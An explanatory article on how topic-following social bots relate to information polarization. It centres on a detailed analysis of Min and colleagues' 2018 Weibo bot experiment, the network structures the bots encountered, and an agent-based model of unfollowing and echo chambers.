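# How social bots that follow and repost by topic affect information polarization on social media

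## Social bots and the two meanings of polarization

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Some social bots choose which accounts to follow by topic. The operator of a simple one gives it a topic, such as celebrity news, and two or three accounts to start from. Every few hours, the bot collects the newest posts from those accounts and discards any that aren't about the topic. It then picks a random repost from the rest and follows the account that the post came from. From then on, it collects that account's posts too. Min, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenetic structure of filter bubble in social networks*, ran bots of this sort on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

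On such platforms, account A can follow account B without B following back. B's posts then reach A, B is one of A's followings, and A is one of B's followers. Reposting ("retweeting" on Twitter, now X) means passing another account's post on to one's own followers. An account's feed is the list of posts the platform shows it.

After a few weeks of this routine, the bot's feed consists largely of posts from accounts that its rule selected. The bot has also added links to the network, and if it reposts, it may change what people see. Researchers use "polarization" in two senses, and whether these effects count as polarization depends on which sense is meant.

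### Kinds of social bot

Many definitions of "bot" include malice. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected 18 definitions from academic papers and several from industry, then proposed a neutral one, in which a bot is an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms and dissolves relationships. A bot need not do all of these. The celebrity-news bot, for example, collects posts and forms relationships but doesn't write anything.

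Spam bots post advertisements and links in bulk. Political bots promote a candidate or a cause, often by reposting what others have written, and usually pass for people. Platforms also have their own bots. The busiest may be AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, which has commented more than 600 million times since 2015, according to Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*. They sorted 3,389 other Reddit bots into 18 types, including gaming, politics and moderation bots. Most were useful or at least harmless, but the sample overrepresents such bots because it came from lists on which Reddit users rate bots, and covert bots tend to delete their accounts before they collect enough votes.

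Newer bots use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to write their text. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a crackdown on automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Researchers also build bots, some to observe a platform and some to change what happens on it. These categories overlap, since a political bot can run on a language model and a researcher can build one to see what it does.

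### How common bots are

Recent estimates of the share of accounts that are fake or automated range from about one in twenty to almost one in two. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's code of conduct on disinformation, puts fake accounts at roughly 4% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Ng and Carley (2025) found that bots averaged about 20% of accounts in Twitter conversations around seven events, with a peak of 43% for the US elections. Their data are older, from events that include the 2019 Canadian elections, the 2020 US elections and the release of two superhero films.

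Part of the gap comes from what each source counts. A fake account isn't necessarily automated. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a personal profile for a pet or a business is fake even if no software is involved. Twitter's disclosures, which *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) cites, likewise cover "false or spam" accounts, and put them below 5% of the daily users to whom the company could show advertisements. Both companies benefit from reporting low numbers because they sell advertisers access to human audiences. Their figures may still be right, but this incentive is a reason not to rely on them alone.

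The choice of sample probably matters more. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) estimated that bots make up 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts in general, an often repeated figure. Contentious subjects attract more bots. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) covers only accounts that endorsed false claims about cancer, and bots made up 48.5% of those accounts and 59.1% of their activity. Counting posts gives a higher share than counting accounts because those bots posted more per account than the humans did.

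Detection software returns a score, so researchers must also choose a cut-off for calling an account a bot. Elmas (2026) notes in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* that Botometer, the most widely used detection service, sets no official threshold. The percentages in the cancer study are averages over thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on a five-point scale, because earlier researchers had used values at both ends of that range. Detectors also misjudge some accounts at any threshold.

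Recent figures for X are scarce, probably partly because Twitter restricted outside access to its data in 2023. Public checks through Botometer fell from about 520 a day that June to none by early July. The service returned in September 2024, but only to supply past scores. For a large platform as a whole, a bot share between a few percent and the mid-teens seems a reasonable guess, with much higher shares in heated political conversations.

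### Information polarization and opinion polarization

Min and colleagues distinguish polarization across a population from polarization of a single account. In opinion polarization, people's views move apart until they form opposing, like-minded groups that ignore dissent. In information polarization, an account comes to see a narrow range of topics or sources.

Information polarization and opinion polarization can each rise without the other. A woman whose feed is half football and half news might drop the news accounts one by one over a year, until football fills nearly everything she sees. Her information polarization has risen a great deal, but her views on immigration have not changed, and she is no further from the people who disagree with her. In a town about to vote on a motorway, everybody might read the same local paper, which prints both sides, while supporters and opponents harden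 their positions until they can barely discuss it. Opinion polarization has risen there, although nobody's reading has narrowed.

A narrow feed may sometimes harden people's views, but that claim needs its own evidence, especially when the feed is narrow by topic. A feed that contains only politics can still include every side of an argument. A bot built on a topic rule also has no opinions to harden, so its feed can show only information polarization.

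### What narrows a feed

People narrow their own feeds through selective exposure, by choosing content and sources that match what they already like or believe. Platforms can also narrow feeds with ranking algorithms, which select and order the posts people see. Min and colleagues call the user's part self-selection and the platform's part pre-selection. They wrote in 2019 that researchers generally agreed self-selection was the main cause of information polarization, and cited a 2015 study of Facebook in support. Feeds have changed a good deal since 2015, so self-selection may no longer be the main cause.

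A human user's own choices are hard to separate from the platform's ranking, since ranking software commonly uses a person's follows and clicks as input. They are easier to separate for a bot, because its operator can collect all the new posts from the accounts it follows and sort them by time. This removes the platform's ordering and leaves only the bot's own rule.

Two tendencies in social networks shape that rule. Homophily is the tendency of similar accounts to connect, as when film fans follow other film fans. Triadic closure is the tendency of accounts to connect when they share a contact. If A has links to both B and C, a link between B and C becomes more likely. Where following is one-sided, triadic closure has a direction. For example, the bot follows A, A reposts something from C, and the bot then follows C.

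The celebrity-news bot relies on both. Its topic filter stands in for homophily, and it discovers new accounts only through reposts. It never finds an account that none of the accounts it follows repost, however much that account posts about celebrities. The filter checks only the post that led the bot to C, not what C posts afterwards. If C turns out to write mostly about cooking, cooking enters the feed. So a strict rule for choosing accounts does not guarantee a narrow feed, and how narrow it gets depends on what the accounts around a topic usually post about.

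### Three measures

The preferred-topic share is the fraction of posts shown to an account that match its preferred topic. Min and colleagues calculate it cumulatively over all visits, so it responds slowly to changes in the feed. Suppose a bot that prefers celebrity news sees 50 posts on its first visit, 40 of them about celebrities, and 50 on its second, 20 of them about celebrities. Its share is 40/50 = 0.8 after the first visit and 60/100 = 0.6 after the second, even though the share on the second visit alone was 20/50 = 0.4.

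A reciprocal tie exists when two accounts follow each other. If ten pairs of accounts are linked and four of those pairs follow each other, 40% of the linked pairs are reciprocal. Counting individual follows instead gives 8 out of 14, or 57%, so a study's figure depends on which count it uses. Posts travel only one way along a one-way follow. A film star with a million followers sees none of their posts unless the star follows some of them back.

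The E–I index describes how separate two groups are. It takes the ties between groups (E, for external), subtracts the ties within groups (I, for internal), and divides by all ties:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

A value of −1 means complete separation, and +1 means that every tie crosses the divide. With 20 ties between two groups and 80 within them, the index is (20 − 80)/100 = −0.6. If bots in either group then add 50 follows, all within their own group, the index drops to (20 − 130)/150, or about −0.73, even though no person has followed or unfollowed anyone. Researchers can therefore mistake this change in network structure for human segregation unless they exclude the bots' own ties.

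### From selection to reach

A topic rule can affect other people through the bot's followers only if several things happen. The bot must select posts that match its topic, follow the accounts they came from, see what those accounts post, and repost some of it. Other accounts must follow the bot, its reposts must appear in their feeds, and someone must look at them.

The later links are weaker than the early ones because they depend on other people. A bot can follow accounts and repost constantly, but it can't make anyone follow it back. Twitter bots mostly retweet and attract fewer followers than humans do, according to *Human-machine social systems*, a review by Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024).

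The number of bots, or of their posts, is a poor guide to the size of their audience, as a case from August 2026 shows. X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American data centres in a way that could manipulate the debate. As Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, identified at least 59 of the 200 accounts and found that none had drawn any engagement. Each had posted two or three times in January before X suspended it. Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts, whereas X's announcement about them got 3.2 million views. Linvill's 59 are fewer than a third of the 200, so some of the others may have drawn some engagement.

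Bots can also have influence without followers. Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that much of the strength of Twitter bots is indirect, because their activity skews what the recommendation system treats as popular. A repost from an account that nobody follows can still add to a post's repost count, and ranking software that uses the count may then show the post to strangers. A bot's follower count alone doesn't capture this influence.

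### Bots as instruments and bots as causes

The bots on Weibo covered only the first three links: they selected, followed and saw, but by design never posted or reposted anything. Min and colleagues used them to measure what reaches an account that sticks to a given rule. Tsvetkova and colleagues mention "drifters", which other researchers have used similarly to measure platform bias. They also mention political bots that researchers built to reduce polarization by promoting opposing views. Because those bots are meant to influence people, the thing to measure is their effect on the people who encounter them.

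Measuring polarization with a bot does not show that bots cause it. If a silent bot's feed fills up with celebrity news, that reflects the bot's rule for following accounts and the accounts around the topic, and people's feeds may not have changed at all. To show that a bot narrowed what people see, a researcher has to compare the feeds of people the bot could affect with those of similar people it could not.

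The bot's feed is closer to a limiting case than to a typical human feed. It shows what someone would see if they chose new sources only by topic. The program applies its filter at every visit for months, while people get bored, follow some accounts out of politeness, and find others through search, recommendations and offline friends.

Even a bot that collects data without posting slightly affects the accounts it follows, since each follow adds one to an account's follower count and the owner may notice. Min and colleagues considered this effect too small to change anyone's behaviour. That is plausible for a single follow, but some people follow back, and a bot with a follower has an audience as soon as its operator lets it repost.

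## What bots that follow by topic end up seeing

The celebrity-news bot in the previous section comes from an experiment that Min and colleagues ran on Weibo between 13 March and 28 September 2018 to measure how far selective exposure alone narrows a feed. They gave each bot a topic, either entertainment or science and technology ("sci-tech"), and compared bots that chose new accounts by topic with bots that chose at random. Entertainment bots that chose by topic ended up with feeds that were nearly two-thirds entertainment, while the feeds of sci-tech bots using the same rule were mostly about other topics.

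### The bot's rule

For each topic, the researchers had a pool of at least 100 accounts that mostly posted or reposted material on it. They chose each bot's two or three starting accounts from these pools.

The bot waited a random two to four hours between visits. On each visit it read only the latest 50 posts in time order, the most that one Weibo page could show. It didn't read older posts, much like a person who follows more accounts than they can keep up with.

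The experimenters then sorted the posts by topic. A text classifier called FastText made a first guess at which posts matched, and at least three experimenters voted on its results. This human check was probably necessary, because the classifier had been trained on about 740,000 Chinese news texts from 2005 to 2011, which don't read much like microblog posts from 2018. *Intelligent social bots uncover the link between user preference and diversity of news consumption* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier preprint on part of the same experiment, describes this training data and credits 35 people in its acknowledgements with sorting posts by hand.

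The bot then picked one matching repost at random and followed its direct source. It had to find accounts through reposts because Weibo restricts access to the lists of who follows whom. If none of the matching posts was a repost, the bot followed nobody on that visit.

The bot stopped once it was following a fixed number of accounts. In the published paper, this cap is 150, after the Dunbar number, a suggested limit on how many stable relationships one person can maintain.

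Since these bots followed accounts but never reposted anything, the experiment can't show what a bot's reposts do to other people.

The rule also has no step for unfollowing, so a bot kept every account it added. Most people are less strict than the bot about which accounts they follow, but they can drop one that turns out to be dull.

### Four groups of bots

In all, 128 bots ran for at least two months each and received about 1.3 million posts, or roughly 10,000 per bot. For each topic, one group of bots selected by topic, as described above, while a control group started from the same accounts but chose among all the reposts it saw, whatever the subject. Each of the four groups had 30 to 34 bots.

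Without the random bots, nobody could tell whether a feed full of celebrity news came from the bot's rule or from starting out among celebrity fans. Within one topic, the random and topic-following bots started from the same accounts and ran on the same platform in the same months, so a difference between them is good evidence of what the rule does. A difference between entertainment and sci-tech is harder to interpret, because the topics also differ in who posts about them and who reposts whom.

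Min and colleagues measured how much of each bot's feed was about its preferred topic. They also measured what proportion of the accounts each bot followed were "like-minded", which here means only that they had the same preferred topic as the bot. They judged each account's topic by its nickname, tags and posts. The averages were as follows.

| Bots | Preferred-topic share at start | Preferred-topic share at end | Like-minded followings at end |
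|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, selecting by topic | 76.77% | 63.78% | 85.32% |
| Entertainment, choosing at random | 76.77% | 19.23% | 15.27% |
| Sci-tech, selecting by topic | 50.00% | about 14.5% | 35.33% |
| Sci-tech, choosing at random | 50.00% | similar to the row above | 14.51% |

The 14.5% is calculated from a ratio in the preprint, where Min and colleagues put the entertainment bots' final share at 4.4 times that of the sci-tech bots. Dividing 63.78% by 4.4 gives about 14.5%.

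### Selection slowed a decline

The share of entertainment in what the topic-selecting entertainment bots saw fell by 13 percentage points, even though they kept adding entertainment accounts. It fell by more than 57 points for the random bots that started from the same accounts, so selecting by topic prevented a much larger drop.

The bot's final feed was a little broader than its starting feed but far narrower than the feed of a bot that chose at random, with a gap of about 44.5 points. The comparison with the random bot is the right one for judging the rule's effect, because the researchers had picked the first two or three accounts for being on topic, and almost any account a bot found later was likely to be less on topic.

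In the first comparison, however, Min and colleagues report in the preprint that the entertainment share dipped early and then stayed level as the bots added more accounts. Because the share is cumulative, a level line means that new posts were arriving in about the same mix as the old ones. The topic-selecting bots were probably still seeing about 64% entertainment in their last weeks. This counts against the popular idea of a filter bubble in which a feed narrows a little more each week.

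A cumulative share lags behind a feed that is still changing. If the share of entertainment in the random entertainment bots' feeds was still falling, less than 19% of what they saw by the end was entertainment, and the true gap was wider than 44.5 points.

### A worked feed

The share probably settled at 64%, even though 85% of the followings were entertainment accounts, because even devoted entertainment accounts post about other things. Some simple algebra gives a rough idea of how much.

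This is an illustration, and it rests on an assumption that nobody has checked, namely that all followings post equally often. Let *x* be the fraction of a like-minded account's posts that are about entertainment, and *y* the same fraction for every other account. The feed of the topic-selecting bots then has to satisfy

0.8532*x* + 0.1468*y* = 0.6378

and the feed of the random bots has to satisfy

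0.1527*x* + 0.8473*y* = 0.1923

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.7005(*x* − *y*) = 0.4455, so *x* − *y* is about 0.636. Substituting this into the second equation gives *y* ≈ 0.095 and *x* ≈ 0.731. On these numbers, like-minded accounts post about entertainment roughly 73% of the time, and other accounts roughly 9.5%.

If that is roughly right, a bot that followed only entertainment accounts would see about 73% entertainment, which is less than the 76.77% it started with. So the rule had almost no room to raise the share, however well it worked. This also suggests that adding an unfollow step would have raised the entertainment result only modestly, from 64% to 73% at most.

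The calculation assumes that all accounts post equally often, which is surely not exactly true. If entertainment accounts post twice as often as others, the same calculation gives about 69% for like-minded accounts and 1% for the rest. If they post half as often, it gives 81% and 14%. The figure for other accounts varies a lot, but the figure for like-minded accounts stays between roughly two-thirds and four-fifths. The equations are also rough because they relate the accounts a bot followed at the end to the posts it saw over the whole run.

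### Why the same rule failed for sci-tech

Selection also affected whom the sci-tech bots followed, more than doubling the proportion of like-minded accounts from 14.51% to 35.33%, but it hardly changed the posts they saw. At the end, only about one post in seven was about sci-tech, and the share was similar for the random bots.

Min and colleagues attribute this to overlap between topics. On Weibo, people interested in sci-tech often follow accounts with other interests, and many kinds of accounts repost sci-tech content. For example, when a general news account reposts an item about a rocket launch, a sci-tech bot follows the item's source. If that source is another general news account, the bot then also receives its posts on weather, sport and crime. A repost about a pop singer is more likely to lead to an account that posts mainly about pop singers. The ranges fit this explanation. The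 least successful topic-selecting entertainment bot had 73.47% like-minded followings, while the most successful sci-tech bot had 47.86%.

By the same algebra, if both kinds of sci-tech bot finished at exactly 14.5%, like-minded accounts must post about sci-tech no more often than other accounts, which would make the label meaningless. A small difference between the two groups of bots would resolve this. If the random bots finished at 11.3%, which might still count as "similar" among 30-odd bots, like-minded accounts would post about sci-tech 24% of the time and others 9%. Those rates seem plausible, and 24% is far below the 73% for entertainment accounts. Following a sci-tech account on Weibo in 2018 probably brought you some sci-tech and many posts on other topics.

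Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers defined each topic. They counted any post that named an entertainer as entertainment. Sci-tech included nature, engineering, digital products, technology companies and universities, but excluded technology companies' financial reports, the prices of digital products, military equipment, environmental conservation and several other subjects. A gadget enthusiast would probably consider a post about the price of a new phone to be about technology, but the researchers' standard excluded it, so a feed that seemed entirely about technology to its reader could still have had a low score.

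The checking process may have had the same effect. Min and colleagues describe the classifier as a way to filter out many non-matching posts before people checked them. If the experimenters looked mainly at the remaining posts, they could remove false matches but would rarely have recovered a post that the classifier had wrongly discarded. Nothing suggests that this was a big problem, but it does mean that the shares are more likely to be too low than too high.

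### The same names over and over

A feed can also be narrow within a topic. Two feeds might both be 64% entertainment, but the entertainment posts in one might cover hundreds of films and singers, while those in the other are all about a single boy band.

For each bot, Min and colleagues calculated what fraction of the on-topic posts it had seen contained a given word. For the topic-selecting entertainment bots, the most common word appeared in up to 40% of these posts on average, while no word exceeded 15% for the sci-tech bots. The frequent words in entertainment feeds were usually celebrities' names and related terms, whereas those in sci-tech feeds were general words such as "China", "technology", "market" and "company".

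In both topics, word frequencies roughly followed a power law, meaning that the number of words falls as a fixed power of their frequency. The exponent was 2.23 for entertainment and 4.74 for sci-tech. The smaller exponent means a slower fall, so very frequent words are much less unusual in the entertainment feeds. If the exponents describe the cumulative curves that the researchers plotted, about one in five words that reach a given frequency in an entertainment feed also reach twice that frequency, compared with about one in 27 in a sci-tech feed.

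If 64 of every 100 posts in a bot's feed are about entertainment and 40% of those contain the same word, then about 26 of the 100 contain it. When that word is a singer's name, about a quarter of the feed mentions one singer. A likely reason is that the bot finds new accounts only through reposts. Fans repost other fans of the same star, so a bot that finds one fan account has a good chance of finding another through it. The word counts alone can't confirm this, and a widely discussed celebrity scandal could produce a similar pattern for a few weeks.

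In the preprint, Min and colleagues define word frequency as a fraction of all the posts a bot saw, but in the published version they define it as a fraction of only the on-topic posts. Dividing by all posts would make sci-tech words appear rarer simply because sci-tech posts were rarer, and the comparison would reveal little about repetition. The published definition avoids this problem, but the results are the same in both versions, so one of the definitions must be a mistake. If the preprint's is correct, the contrast in repetition is weaker than it looks.

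### The preprint and its 80%

The preprint covers 68 bots, 34 per topic, and about 630,000 posts. It has no random groups, and its cap on followings is 120 instead of 150. Its figures for the topic-selecting bots match the published ones to the second decimal place, and the dates are the same. It almost certainly describes the same bots before the researchers added the random ones, rather than a second experiment that confirms the first.

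The two papers give different caps on followings, but if the topic-selecting bots are the same in both, they can't have had two caps. Possibly they stopped at 120 and only the random bots went on to 150, which would make the comparison slightly uneven. Even so, 30 extra followings seem unlikely to explain a gap of 44.5 points, especially as the share of the topic-selecting entertainment bots had levelled off well before the end.

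A bigger discrepancy concerns the main result. In the preprint's abstract, Min and colleagues write that about 80% of the information consumed by entertainment bots was of the same type, but in their results section they report 63.78% at the end of the run. The 80% is closer to the share at the start (76.77%) or the proportion of like-minded followings (85.32%), and may be a loose rounding of one of them. It overstates how narrow the final feeds were, and the published abstract omits it. For these feeds, 64% is the better single figure.

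The preprint's abstract also makes the larger claim that a user's preference played a more crucial role in limiting diversity than self-selection or pre-selection did, but the experiment doesn't support that ranking. All 68 bots used the same selection rule, so the experiment couldn't show how much selection mattered. Weibo's algorithm didn't order any of their feeds, so it couldn't show the effect of pre-selection either. Once random bots were added, selection made a difference of 44.5 points in entertainment and almost none in sci-tech. The published paper concludes more cautiously that selective exposure is important but not sufficient, and that its effect depends on the topic.

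### Objections to the comparison

The entertainment bots' much higher starting share doesn't seem to explain why they finished above the sci-tech bots. In their preprint, Min and colleagues split the 34 sci-tech bots into 14 that started at 60% or more, 11 that started between 30% and 60%, and 9 that started below 30%. All three groups averaged under 20% at the end. The top group started roughly level with the entertainment bots but lost at least 40 points on average, while the entertainment bots lost 13.

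The check isn't perfect. The researchers had trouble finding accounts that posted almost exclusively about sci-tech, and they say the effect of the starting accounts needs closer study. Nine bots also started below 30%, which is strange because the researchers had looked for accounts that were mostly on topic. The most likely reason is that a first visit to two or three accounts yields few posts, so any one bot's starting share is mostly noise.

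The bots may also not have been independent of one another. One comparison in the preprint covers 2,675 followings of entertainment bots and 1,622 of sci-tech bots, but 34 bots per topic with at least 100 followings each should have at least 3,400. Some data may be missing, but probably many bots had found the same accounts. If so, the significance tests, which treat every bot as independent, make the results look more certain than they are. I don't expect this to undermine the entertainment result, where the gap is enormous, but it is a reason not to rely on the smaller differences.

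The rule was also quite loose, since a bot judged an account by a single post. Min and colleagues suggest that a bot that checked the account's history, tags and profile picture might behave differently. A stricter rule could change little in the worked entertainment feed. In sci-tech, though, almost two-thirds of the followed accounts weren't like-minded, so a stricter rule might produce a narrow feed. The sci-tech result therefore may not hold for bots that look beyond a single post.

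### From two topics in 2018 to other feeds

The researchers chose entertainment and sci-tech because posts on both could spread freely on Weibo, and because the topics overlap little and attract different users. A comparison of only two topics can't show which of their many differences matters. Min and colleagues suggest sport, finance and politics for further tests. Politics would be especially interesting but would need a different measure, because a preferred-topic share can't distinguish a feed with one side of an argument from a feed with both.

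Each bot also had exactly one interest, unlike most people. Somebody who likes films, physics and cooking could follow accounts on all three and see a fairly varied feed, yet still have a high preferred-topic share because nearly every post would match one of those interests. The share would then measure the person's satisfaction with the feed more than the feed's narrowness. The researchers leave open how several interests combine.

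Leaving out the ranking algorithm isolated the bots' rule, but it also made their feeds unlike those of ordinary users, even at the time. According to Weibo's chief executive, Gaofei Wang, in *WB Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the home feed originally showed the newest posts first. In 2016 the company began prioritizing unread posts from followed accounts, and in 2018 it introduced separate feeds based on relationships and interests. In the first half of 2025 it put the interest-based feed first, and recommended content rose to 43% of what users consumed in the home feed. By November, Weibo's *Announcement of Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025) described the recommendation feed as the main product interface.

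The rule an account uses to choose whom to follow now determines much less of what it sees on Weibo. Suppose a bot gets 57% of its feed from accounts it follows and 43% from recommendations, and 64% of the posts from followed accounts are about entertainment, as in the experiment. If every recommendation is also about entertainment, the whole feed is about 79% entertainment. If the recommendations contain only as much entertainment as the random bots saw, the figure is about 45%. The platform's recommendations could therefore make the feed much narrower or broader than the bot's rule would on its own.

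Studies of Chinese platforms disagree about which of these is more likely. Li's *The Filter Bubble Effect of Algorithmic Ranking on Social Media* compared changes in users' behaviour on Sina Weibo, the platform used in this experiment, and its rival Tencent Weibo. It found that users' range of interests shrank after ranking algorithms came in, and that the effect grew over time. A dissertation, *Algorithmic impacts on social media*, appears to use the same comparison and also finds that users consumed less diverse content. This method can separate the effect of ranking from general trends if users of the two platforms would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is a strong assumption for two competing companies.

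The evidence on the other side includes a randomized experiment, which doesn't need that assumption. Huang (2025) worked with WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, on its "Top Stories" feed. Users left to themselves tended to engage with redundant, less diverse content, but the algorithm increased their engagement with novel content. In *News Diversity Under Algorithms*, Shi and Li (2025) used programmed agents to test Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found that Douyin's personalized news covered more categories than chance would produce, and that the algorithm did more than human choices to bring in diverse topics.

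The WeChat result is more convincing about cause because the study was randomized, but WeChat and Weibo are different products. Weibo's ranking may have narrowed feeds while WeChat's broadened them. None of these studies combined a ranking algorithm with a rule like the one Min and colleagues used, so it is unknown whether ranking narrows or broadens what topic-following bots see.

### Later work

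No other group seems to have repeated the Weibo experiment, on Weibo or elsewhere. The Douyin tests are probably its closest successor. Later field experiments have also used bots, but those in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* chose at random on Twitter and had no preferred topic.

Two of the original researchers, Yong Min and Xiaogang Jin, later wrote *The role of degree correlation in shaping filter bubbles in social networks* (2021) with Zhang, Xuan and colleagues. It presents a mathematical model of how information spreads through a network. In the model, a filter bubble's internal structure can be enough to resist information its members don't prefer, even if its links to the outside aren't sparse. This could explain the entertainment result, but the study doesn't replicate it, because the researchers ran no new bots and collected no new feeds.

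A direct re-analysis would be fairly easy. *Data from: Endogenetic structure of filter bubble in social networks* (Min, 2019) provides public access to the collected Weibo data and the Java code. A researcher could search the 84 megabytes of files for the final share of the random sci-tech bots, check which cap applied to which group, and replace the assumption of equal posting with actual counts.

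## How selective following reshapes the network

By the end of the Weibo experiment, each bot followed at least 100 accounts, and many of those accounts followed one another. Min and colleagues mapped these links to find out why the same rule had produced a narrow feed in entertainment and a broad one in sci-tech. The entertainment networks were roughly star-shaped, with many accounts following a few popular ones that rarely followed back. The sci-tech networks had more mutual links and more closely knit groups.

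Weibo's users had made these links themselves, so the maps show what kind of neighbourhood the rule led a bot into, but little about how the bot changed it. Evidence on how a network changes when everyone follows similar accounts comes mostly from simulations.

### Stars and clusters on Weibo

The two kinds of network had similar density, which is the share of all possible follows that exist, and in both, a few accounts had very many followers while most had few. But the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two accounts linked to the same third account are also linked to each other, was 35% higher in the sci-tech networks. Min and colleagues found this counterintuitive because researchers had usually pictured a filter bubble as a dense community, yet here the more closely knit networks had the broader feeds.

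In their preprint, Min and colleagues also report that about 60% of follows in sci-tech networks were returned, compared with 40% in entertainment networks. The two accounts followed each other in about 43% of linked pairs in sci-tech networks and 25% in entertainment networks.

In sci-tech, accounts with many followers tended to follow many others (a correlation of 0.6), but this tendency was much weaker in entertainment (0.2). The accounts that entertainment bots followed had, on average, 23% more followers than those that sci-tech bots followed, and followed 54% fewer accounts. These two averages are unreliable because a handful of celebrities can change them substantially.

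To describe the pattern more exactly, the researchers counted motifs, which are small arrangements of links that recur in a network. For two linked accounts, they asked whether the link was one-way or mutual, and whether one account was much more central than the other, meaning that it had over ten more followers. This gives five possible motifs:

- a one-way link from a less central account to a more central one;
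- a one-way link from a more central account to a less central one;
- a one-way link between accounts of similar standing;
- a mutual link between a more central and a less central account;
- a mutual link between accounts of similar standing.

Entertainment networks had more one-way links from less central accounts to more central ones, as when a fan follows a film star, while sci-tech networks had more mutual links between the two. Min and colleagues also studied groups of three accounts, mainly closed triangles, in which each account is linked to both others. Sci-tech networks had more triangles with at least two mutual links.

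The researchers also redrew some of the networks without one-way links. The sci-tech network stayed densely connected around the same hubs. The entertainment network became sparse, and its former hubs ended up at the edge because hardly any of their links were mutual.

### Following one post through each network

Suppose five film fans, A to E, all follow H, a popular account that posts film news. H follows nobody, and the fans don't follow each other. Anything H posts reaches all five. One day A posts about a flood in her town. None of the other five accounts follows A, so none of them sees the post, and it can't spread within the group.

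Now suppose H follows all five fans back. A's post about the flood reaches H, and if H reposts it, it also reaches B, C, D and E. Even if each fan posts only one off-topic item a day and H reposts only a tenth of what it sees, H passes on an off-topic item about every other day. Min and colleagues explain the broader sci-tech feeds in much this way. They add that the hub's own interests may shift as it sees more varied posts, which would change what it broadcasts to everyone else.

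Fans in a star network don't see each other's posts, but they do see the hub's. If the hub, H, posts about the flood, all five fans see it, so their feeds are only as narrow as H's posts.

The explanation also fits the bot less well than the fans. The Weibo bots followed both hubs and accounts at the edge. A bot that follows all six accounts sees A's post in either network. With mutual links, it may see the post again when H reposts it, and over the following weeks it may see more varied posts from H and the other fans. The star network would therefore make off-topic posts rarer in the bot's feed without removing them.

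Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the links. Min and colleagues observed that one topic had star-like networks and narrow feeds while another had reciprocal networks and broad feeds, but this is a correlation across two topics. The topic itself could easily have produced both the network shape and the breadth of the feeds. Film stars can't follow back millions of fans, which would make an entertainment network star-like, and devoted entertainment accounts post mostly about entertainment, which would narrow their followers' feeds.

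A comparison within one topic would be more informative. The researchers compared the networks of the two topic-selecting groups, but they also had entertainment bots that chose at random and ended up with much broader feeds. If those bots' networks were just as star-like, then a star-like structure probably doesn't narrow a feed.

Min and colleagues suggest that the reciprocal pattern reflects how the scientific community communicates. That inference seems weak, because most accounts in those networks weren't sci-tech accounts. The pattern may reflect the behavior of ordinary Weibo users with mixed interests more than that of scientists.

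### A model of following and unfollowing

The Weibo bots only added links, but people also remove them, and in simulations unfollowing matters a great deal. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors ("agents") act according to rules, to study what happens when agents follow, unfollow and repost by similarity.

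Each agent has an opinion between −1 and +1, initially random, and follows some of the others at random. Its screen shows the latest posts and reposts from the accounts it follows. At each step, the program picks one agent, *i*, and updates its opinion:

*o*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *o*ᵢ(*t*) + *μ* × [Σⱼ *I*ⱼ (*m*ⱼ − *o*ᵢ(*t*))] / [Σⱼ *I*ⱼ]

Here *o*ᵢ(*t*) is the agent's opinion at step *t*, and *m*ⱼ is the opinion in message *j* on its screen. *I*ⱼ is 1 if the message is concordant, meaning that *m*ⱼ differs from the agent's opinion by less than a tolerance *ε*, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all the messages on the screen. The agent ignores messages too far from its own opinion and moves part of the way towards the average of the rest. The strength of influence, *μ*, determines how far it moves.

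For example, suppose an agent has an opinion of 0.2, a tolerance of 0.4 and an influence strength of 0.5. Its screen shows messages at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.6. The agent ignores the last message because it is 0.8 away, which exceeds the tolerance. The other three are on average 0.2 above the agent's opinion, so its opinion moves half that distance, to 0.3.

The agent then posts something. With probability *p* it reposts a concordant message, and otherwise it writes a new one that expresses its own opinion. With probability *q* it also picks a random discordant message, unfollows the account that delivered it, and follows another account instead. In the example, it would drop whoever delivered the message at −0.6. Sasahara and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the replacement:

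- random: any account the agent doesn't already follow;
- repost: the original author of a repost on the agent's screen;
- recommendation: an account that recently posted a concordant message.

The repost rule is close to how the Weibo bots found new accounts, although those bots also required the repost to match their topic.

### What tolerance and unfollowing do

The tolerance, *ε*, largely determines how many groups form. If it is large enough, all agents end up in one group with a single opinion. At 0.4, they form two groups on average, and smaller values produce more. Sasahara and colleagues call this split polarization even if the groups aren't at the extremes. Under the rule, no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent at the start, because opinions move only towards messages that other agents have posted.

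The researchers then set tolerance to 0.4 and varied influence (*μ*) and unfollowing (*q*). When agents influenced each other but never unfollowed (*μ* = 0.1, *q* = 0), the links stayed the same, but opinions could still split into groups after a long time. When agents unfollowed but never changed their minds (*μ* = 0, *q* = 0.1), like-minded agents slowly gathered, and the network could take a very long time to separate. In simulations of 100 agents, the network separated roughly ten times faster when both values were above 0.1 than when either was weak.

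The case without influence is the closest to a network of topic-following accounts, because a topic bot never changes its topic. In that case, a network can sort itself into groups without anyone changing their opinion. The analogy is limited because the model places every opinion on one line, while topics such as football, cooking and celebrity news have no natural order.

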